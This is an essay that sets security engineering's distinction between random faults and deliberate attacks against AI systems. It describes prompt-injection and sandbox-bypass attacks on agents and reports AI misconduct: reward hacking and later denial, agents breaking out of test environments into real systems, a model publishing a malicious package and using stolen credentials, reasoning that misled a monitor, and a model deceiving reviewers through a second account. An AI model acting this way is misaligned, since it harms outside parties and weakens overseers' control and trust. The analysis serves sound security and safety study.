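Another of Driscoll's cases involved a military system with three redundant trays of electronics in a single "bullet-proof" enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its casing went through the other two.

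These faults count as random failures because nobody chose them, though an enemy could hardly have chosen better ones. An attacker who succeeds has a reason to try again, but diodes don't start cracking more often after one crack does a lot of damage, so engineers can count cracked diodes and estimate how many to expect.

The shuttle case supports the hope at the end of Anderson and Needham's paper that programming Satan's computer would teach engineers something about programming Murphy's. They thought it would help especially with fault-tolerant systems. A designer who assumes that any component may send conflicting messages to the others protects the system against the cracked diode without having to anticipate it. Driscoll likewise concludes that no amount of redundancy is enough without tolerance of Byzantine faults. Such tolerance wouldn't have saved the three trays, however, because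 the problem was that they shared a box.

Defences against random failure are much less useful against an adversary. A 32-bit checksum, a number computed from a message to detect errors, misses random corruption about once in four billion cases, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key, detects both random corruption and deliberate changes.

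### Why testing leaves so many bugs

Anderson was also working on random failure at about this time, with Robert Brady and Robin Ball. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), they set out to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly. If a bug affects a fraction E of all tests, the chance that it survives t random tests is e^(−Et), which shrinks quickly. But in large systems, the chance that the next test fails falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. This pattern was first observed in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

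Brady and colleagues proved that the fast curves for single bugs can add up to the slow curve for the system. For example, after 1,000 tests a bug that affects one test in ten is almost certainly gone, while a bug that affects one in a million is almost certainly still there but rarely causes a failure. Most failures then come from bugs that affect about one test in a thousand, of which more than a third have survived. After 10,000 tests, most come from bugs that affect about one in ten thousand. A large program has bugs of every degree of rarity, so as testing removes the more common ones, there are always rarer ones left to cause failures.

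The mean time to failure is therefore about t/k, which grows only in proportion to the amount of testing. Safety engineers already had a rule that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Under the model's assumptions, less testing can't be expected to give the same reliability.

The number of bugs falls far more slowly than the failure rate. In the model, it is about N₀ − k log t, where N₀ is the number at the start and t is the amount of testing. Each tenfold increase in testing makes the program ten times as reliable but removes only about 2.3k bugs. Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law, in which testing removes the fewest bugs needed for the program to pass its tests.

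The remaining bugs do little harm as long as people use the program in the way the testers did. Brady and colleagues warn that a change in use may trigger these bugs, and that a tester's results are almost useless for predicting how the program will perform for a customer. Their model doesn't include an attacker, but an attacker is an extreme case of such a change, because he looks for inputs that testers and customers never tried.

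### One attacker against ten million hours

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson introduced an attacker. He imagines a product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into the British Army's computer, but his day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson calculates that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug.

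There is a slip in the arithmetic. A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours produce one discovery per 1,000 hours. Paddy's single bug is right, but Brian should find 10,000, which is 1% of the total. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson tells the story again with ten times as many hours for the defender, and the figures fit:

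| Version | Defender's hours a year | Bugs found in a year | Chance of having found a given bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, as printed | 10 million | 100,000 | 10% |
| 2001, corrected | 10 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2020 | 100 million | 100,000 | 10% |

Anderson also writes in 2001 that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years. With 10 million hours a year, his chance of having found it by then is still slightly under 10%, and with 100 million it is about 63%. Both errors overstate the defender's chances, so correcting them strengthens Anderson's argument.

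Paddy is no cleverer than Brian in this model, and both find bugs by luck. Paddy has the advantage because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the one Paddy has. In the 2020 version, the attacker has a small team and finds ten bugs in a year, and the chance that the defender has found all ten is about one in ten billion.

The calculation depends on the bugs being independent and equally useful to an attacker. Anderson calculates that if only 1% of them matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. But if half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for some data, a new compiler might remove them all. Correlation between bugs therefore helps the defender here, although it ruins redundancy. The defender could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for someone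 to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make work harder for the developers whose applications they wanted to attract.

### Can random tests find security flaws?

Schneier wrote in 1999 that "No amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw." The owner of an encrypted phone can make calls on it, and try and fail to eavesdrop on them, without learning whether the phone is secure. Schneier preferred expert reviews, although they are slow and expensive, and a review of version 1.0 is of little use in judging version 1.1.

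Irvine, in *Security*, describes a flaw that fits his claim well. Someone has tampered with a system so that entering a secret eight-character user name and then a secret eight-character password gives complete control. The person who planted this trapdoor can use it with a single login. A tester who can only type at the login prompt would have to try about 10^38 combinations, which would take a billion machines, each running ten million tests a second, more than 10^14 years.

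Other flaws have appeared in ordinary use. Early remote-control car keys sent a fixed 16-bit code, and drivers occasionally found that they had unlocked somebody else's car. By the mid-1990s, according to *Protocols*, another chapter of Anderson's 2020 edition, there were devices that tried every code in turn. At ten codes a second, a thief could expect to open a particular car in under an hour or, in a car park with a hundred such cars in range, one of them in under a minute. The accidents and the attacks had the same cause, so anyone who had taken the accidents seriously could have foreseen the attacks.

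Fuzzing produces such accidents on purpose. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often means the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker who can control what it writes may be able to take over the machine. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches, and make new inputs by altering the ones that reached a new part. Security teams routinely use fuzzing to find exploitable flaws.

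Schneier could reply that fuzzing isn't functional testing, since nobody checks whether the program does its job. That would defend the sentence, but not the general lesson he drew from it, that the testing process "won't catch anything". Fuzzing works when a reasonable share of strange inputs trigger the flaw and the failure is visible. It would almost certainly miss Irvine's trapdoor, because only one input in 10^38 opens it. It would be a poor way to find Lowe's attack, which consists of six well-formed messages in the right order and doesn't make anything crash.

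Irvine's own position is more defensible. Adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, she says that tests can reveal malicious code but never prove that there is none. She recommends functional tests to catch obvious flaws, then penetration testing, in which experts list the flaws they suspect, rank them, check them and look for others of the same type. Anderson puts more weight on the testers' motives. He considers a review by people who want the system to pass essentially useless compared with one by people seriously trying to break it. IBM had two cryptography teams, in New York and North Carolina, that tried to break each other's work.

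### Attackers have limits too

In the usual model of Satan's computer, Charlie finds any attack that exists. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objects that real attackers have limited ingenuity. Cryptographers accept that an attacker's computing power is limited, but still treat him as an "omnipotent programmer" who will discover every feasible attack. Pavlovic thinks defenders could gain by studying their attackers and by making systems harder to understand. He adds that an attacker needs only one weak point to get in, but once inside has to cover every trace to stay hidden, because the defender needs to spot only one.

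Lowe's attack needs hardly any computing, yet it took seventeen years to find, which gives Pavlovic some support. But a designer cannot rely much on the limits of attackers' ingenuity, because they protect a system only until one person finds an attack and tells others. Once Lowe had published his attack, anyone could use it.

### What *Security Engineering* took from the paper

Anderson published *Security Engineering* in 2001 and revised it in 2008 (*Preface to the Third Edition*). The 2008 edition opens with *What Is Security Engineering?*, where he defines the field as building systems "to remain dependable in the face of malice, error, or mischance", a definition the 2020 edition keeps. It covers both malice, as in Satan's computer, and the error and mischance of Murphy's. Schneier's foreword distinguishes the two more sharply, describing security engineering as different from any other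 kind of programming.

The 1995 paper's influence is clearest in the chapter on protocols, where Anderson suggests that if the field has a core theme, it may be the study of protocols. He applies the paper's advice about stating assumptions by telling readers to ask whether a protocol's threat model is realistic and whether the protocol deals with it. One of his examples is an early South African electricity meter that checked only that each prepayment code differed from the one before, so a customer could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them forever.

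A version of the postal-chess trick works on modern cars with keyless entry, which unlock when they detect their key nearby. A thief holds one radio relay near the owner's front door and leaves another by the car. The relays pass signals between the car and the key inside the house, so the two complete a correct exchange and the car unlocks. Vehicle thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017, after years of decline, and Anderson links the rise to such attacks.

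By 2020 Anderson was treating safety and security together. In *Secure Systems Development*, he explains that he taught security separately from software engineering, which emphasized safety, until he combined them in 2017. Accidents can leave a system open to attack, and attacks can make it dangerous. Some methods work for both, such as the diagrams that start from a disaster and branch back through its possible causes. Safety engineers call them fault trees, and security engineers call them threat trees. But the two fields can conflict, since safety certification can delay an urgent security patch.

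Random failure can also do more harm than attacks. Anderson estimates that infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients, kill about as many people as cars do, and that many of the deaths come from confusing controls. He shows two pumps sold as the same model, where nurses increase the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other. He says these deaths attract little attention unless someone suspects hostile intent.

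Probabilities are harder to share between the two fields. Banks estimate a yearly loss by multiplying the cost of an incident by the number they expect in a year. In Anderson's example, tellers steal $3,240 each time, 200 times a year, for a yearly loss of $648,000, and a bank has good records of such thefts. A fraud on the international payment network might cost $50 million and happen once in 200 years, for a yearly loss of $250,000, but Anderson warns that the "once in 200 years" is largely guesswork.

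## Whether AI failures are random or adversarial

Developers can count how often an AI model misbehaves, but how useful the count is depends on the cause. An outsider may have planted text that misleads the model. The model may have used a loophole that nobody planted while searching for a good result. Or an attacker may be using the model to find flaws in other people's software.

### Text that a model takes for instructions

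A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces more of them. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, until it finishes a task. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model reads and follows them as if they came from its user.

Simon Willison's blog collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a case from July 2026 in which Håkon Måløy found that Microsoft's Copilot would follow instructions hidden in a Word document that a user had given it as a source. Copilot could alter the new document it was helping to write and copy the hidden instructions into it, so the instructions could spread to other documents.

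In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier trace the weakness to the way language models work. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, a cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots. A pilot's radar was hard to fool because an enemy had to interfere with it physically. An agent that reads the open web takes its observations from anyone who can publish a page, so it can interpret every page accurately and still do what an adversary wants.

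Raghavan and Schneier argue that filtering won't solve prompt injection, because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence and nothing marks which tokens have authority. If a developer puts delimiters around untrusted text, the attacker can write delimiters too. If the developer ranks some instructions above others, the attacker can claim the higher rank. Adding a second model to check the first gives the attacker two models to attack. They conclude that the problem may be unsolvable in today's language models, and that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

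Charlie, who controls the network in Anderson and Needham's protocols, also decides what Bob reads, but Bob runs a fixed program that Charlie can't change. With a language model, a message can change what the program does next. Stating who wrote each message, as the Explicitness Principle requires, helps only if the recipient acts on the label. Developers do label the parts of a conversation, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models can be more sensitive to the style of a passage than to its label. Willison quotes an example in which a request for a drug recipe included an invented policy, written like a model's private reasoning, that allowed such requests from anyone wearing green, and some models accepted the policy.

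Current models nevertheless resist most prompt injections. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, tested coding agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's proposed actions and can block them. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by email, and 6,000 attempts failed.

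If the 720 attempts had been independent random draws, zero successes would imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can invent others. In August Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive containing a file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules. When the agent ran an ordinary-looking program, Python loaded his file instead of the standard module. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

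Willison accepts a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed hostile instructions. But it fits Raghavan and Schneier's argument that an adversary can control an agent through what the agent finds. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to attack should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no valuable credentials. A sandbox limits the damage from attacks that nobody tested for.

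### Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation

A system can find a damaging option without anyone attacking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

Yudkowsky begins by noting that a system that maximises a score takes the highest-scoring option it can find, whether or not its designers thought of it. Anyone who predicts what it will do is therefore claiming that every other option scores lower. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. Both might earn some reward, but Yudkowsky points out that the AI could earn far more by creating devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Once the key is revealed, the apparently random data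 compresses to almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's next premise is that people are bad at finding such options in their own designs. He compares them to programmers who invent a cipher, see that the output looks random and imagine the attacker giving up. But a designer who relies on a powerful optimiser has to be right about all its options, much as a cryptographer has to be right about all attacks. Yudkowsky expresses the difference from ordinary engineering in terms of logic, roughly as follows:

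```
Bridge:  there is a design d such that d stands up
Cipher:  there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d survives a
```

Testing can't prove the second statement, and the same holds for an AI design if "attack" becomes "option the system can find".

The last premise is that a system much cleverer than its designers will find options they can't foresee, so they can't rely on blocking those options. Yudkowsky imagines a password-checking program in a fortress, with a mathematical proof that it only answers "Yep" or "Nope". The program compares one character at a time and takes slightly longer to refuse a guess whose first characters are right, so a cryptographer can recover the password by timing the refusals. He concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm, with fortresses as a possible backup. He considers an AI defective if it would hurt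 people once it knew everything and could do anything, even while it is too weak to hurt them.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by a professional security tester, gives an example of why blocking fails. Every year the tester reported the same web vulnerability to the same client. Each time, the client wrote a more complicated filter against the latest attack instead of fixing how the program handled its output, and the next year a slightly different attack got through.

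### Too much of the right goal, or the wrong goal

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objects that the argument conflates two problems. In the first, developers optimise a system for X and are unhappy with the result when it achieves X. In the second, they optimise for X but get a system that pursues a different goal, Y. The commenter finds it "pretty defensible" to assume that a maximiser may maximise very well, but calls the idea that training may produce a malicious superintelligence "considerably more speculative". The commenter also sees no argument on the page that this problem resembles defending against an intelligent opponent.

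The reply is that Y is the usual result. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people have no explicit drive to do so and need technical training even to understand the criterion. This is related to security because an advanced system pursuing Y may pretend to pursue X. Developers who have removed every difference they noticed are then like a cryptographer who has fixed every known hole but may have missed others.

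This explains why a hidden wrong goal would be a security problem, but the example of evolution shows only that goals can diverge, not that systems will hide the divergence. Evidence of concealment therefore matters more to this dispute than evidence of rule-breaking.

Another comment on the page suggests looking for workable approaches to AI safety first and adopting the security mindset later. Some approaches would fail for ordinary reasons, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run, and studying stranger failures leaves less time to deal with these. The commenter guesses that the same order would have been right in the early days of cryptography. The advice depends on having time to switch, and the commenter finds the arguments for very rapid AI progress implausible.

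### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

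The tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

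The results support Yudkowsky's premise that a system can find loopholes without an attacker. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available but cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a stronger system doesn't always exploit more loopholes. Differences in how developers train their models probably matter more than capability, which fits Yudkowsky's conclusion that a system's aims are the first defence.

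Low rates can be misleading, though. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Anyone who knew the bad scenario could make the first model cheat at will, while the second model's failures would be closer to random. Models may also deny cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

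Cheating can also do serious damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic later simulated parts of this attack. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments encouraging reward hacking, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

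### Reckless break-ins

The simulation was part of an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

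In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before it registered an account. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database.

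Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing all this as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original upload route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

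Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. In the four incidents, it found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. In the commenter's terms, the models pursued X too hard, and nothing showed that they had acquired a hostile Y. The distinction made little difference to the company with the leaked credentials, because a model had still entered its database after spending hours looking for a way to complete its task.

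These failures also did not behave like random faults. Anthropic had first found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or one in 47,000. When it later simulated exercises that could only be solved outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Still, a failure that looks extremely rare across all tests can be common when a task can only be solved by going out of scope. An adversary could deliberately create the same conditions that the original configuration error created by accident.

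The finding of no concealment has limits. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Anthropic found no evidence that the model intended this, but the reasoning still made the attack harder to notice.

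The assessment also left out an incident at AISI in July, in which Mythos 5 tried to deceive people. Willison says it submitted malicious code to a real software project while trying to solve an exercise. When someone warned that the code contained malware, the model denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and planned to delay the post so that the two accounts wouldn't look coordinated. This weakens the commenter's distinction, because a system can apparently deceive people while pursuing a task it was given.

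In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes the Hugging Face break-in as more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and says that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but adds that Claude should behave well when other defences fail, and in these cases it didn't.

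### When attack becomes cheap

The Hugging Face agents also show what AI can do to deployed systems. In Anthropic's simplified version of the attack, the agent exploits a package manager to get administrator credentials and control of a machine with internet access. It then uploads a malicious dataset to Hugging Face to leak a service token, and uses the token to read private data. An attacker has to find each weakness and work out how to combine them, which used to require a skilled person.

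AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a more controlled test, on an enterprise network that AISI built. People had modelled the threats to the network and reviewed its security design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Both models solved the test. Schneier had preferred expert review to testing, but here AI found a route that the review had left open. The network was a test range, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public versions.

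Cheap AI labour undermines the assumption that attackers have small budgets. In Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug a year, while Brian, the defender, finds about 1% of all the bugs. If AI gives only Paddy a thousand times as many hours, he finds about 1,000 bugs, and Brian has found only about ten of those. Pavlovic's point that attackers have limited ingenuity is also weaker if attackers can buy more ingenuity by using AI.

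Defenders can use the same tools, however. If Brian's hours also increase a thousandfold, he has 10 billion, and only about 45 of the million bugs escape him. The chance that Paddy has found any of those 45 is then under 5%. On Anderson's assumptions, making search equally easy for both sides would favour the defender, because Brian could find nearly every bug.

This works only if Brian searches in time and can fix what he finds. Microsoft had 144 days to deal with the self-copying Word instructions before Måløy's work became public. Willison reports that Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack by then.
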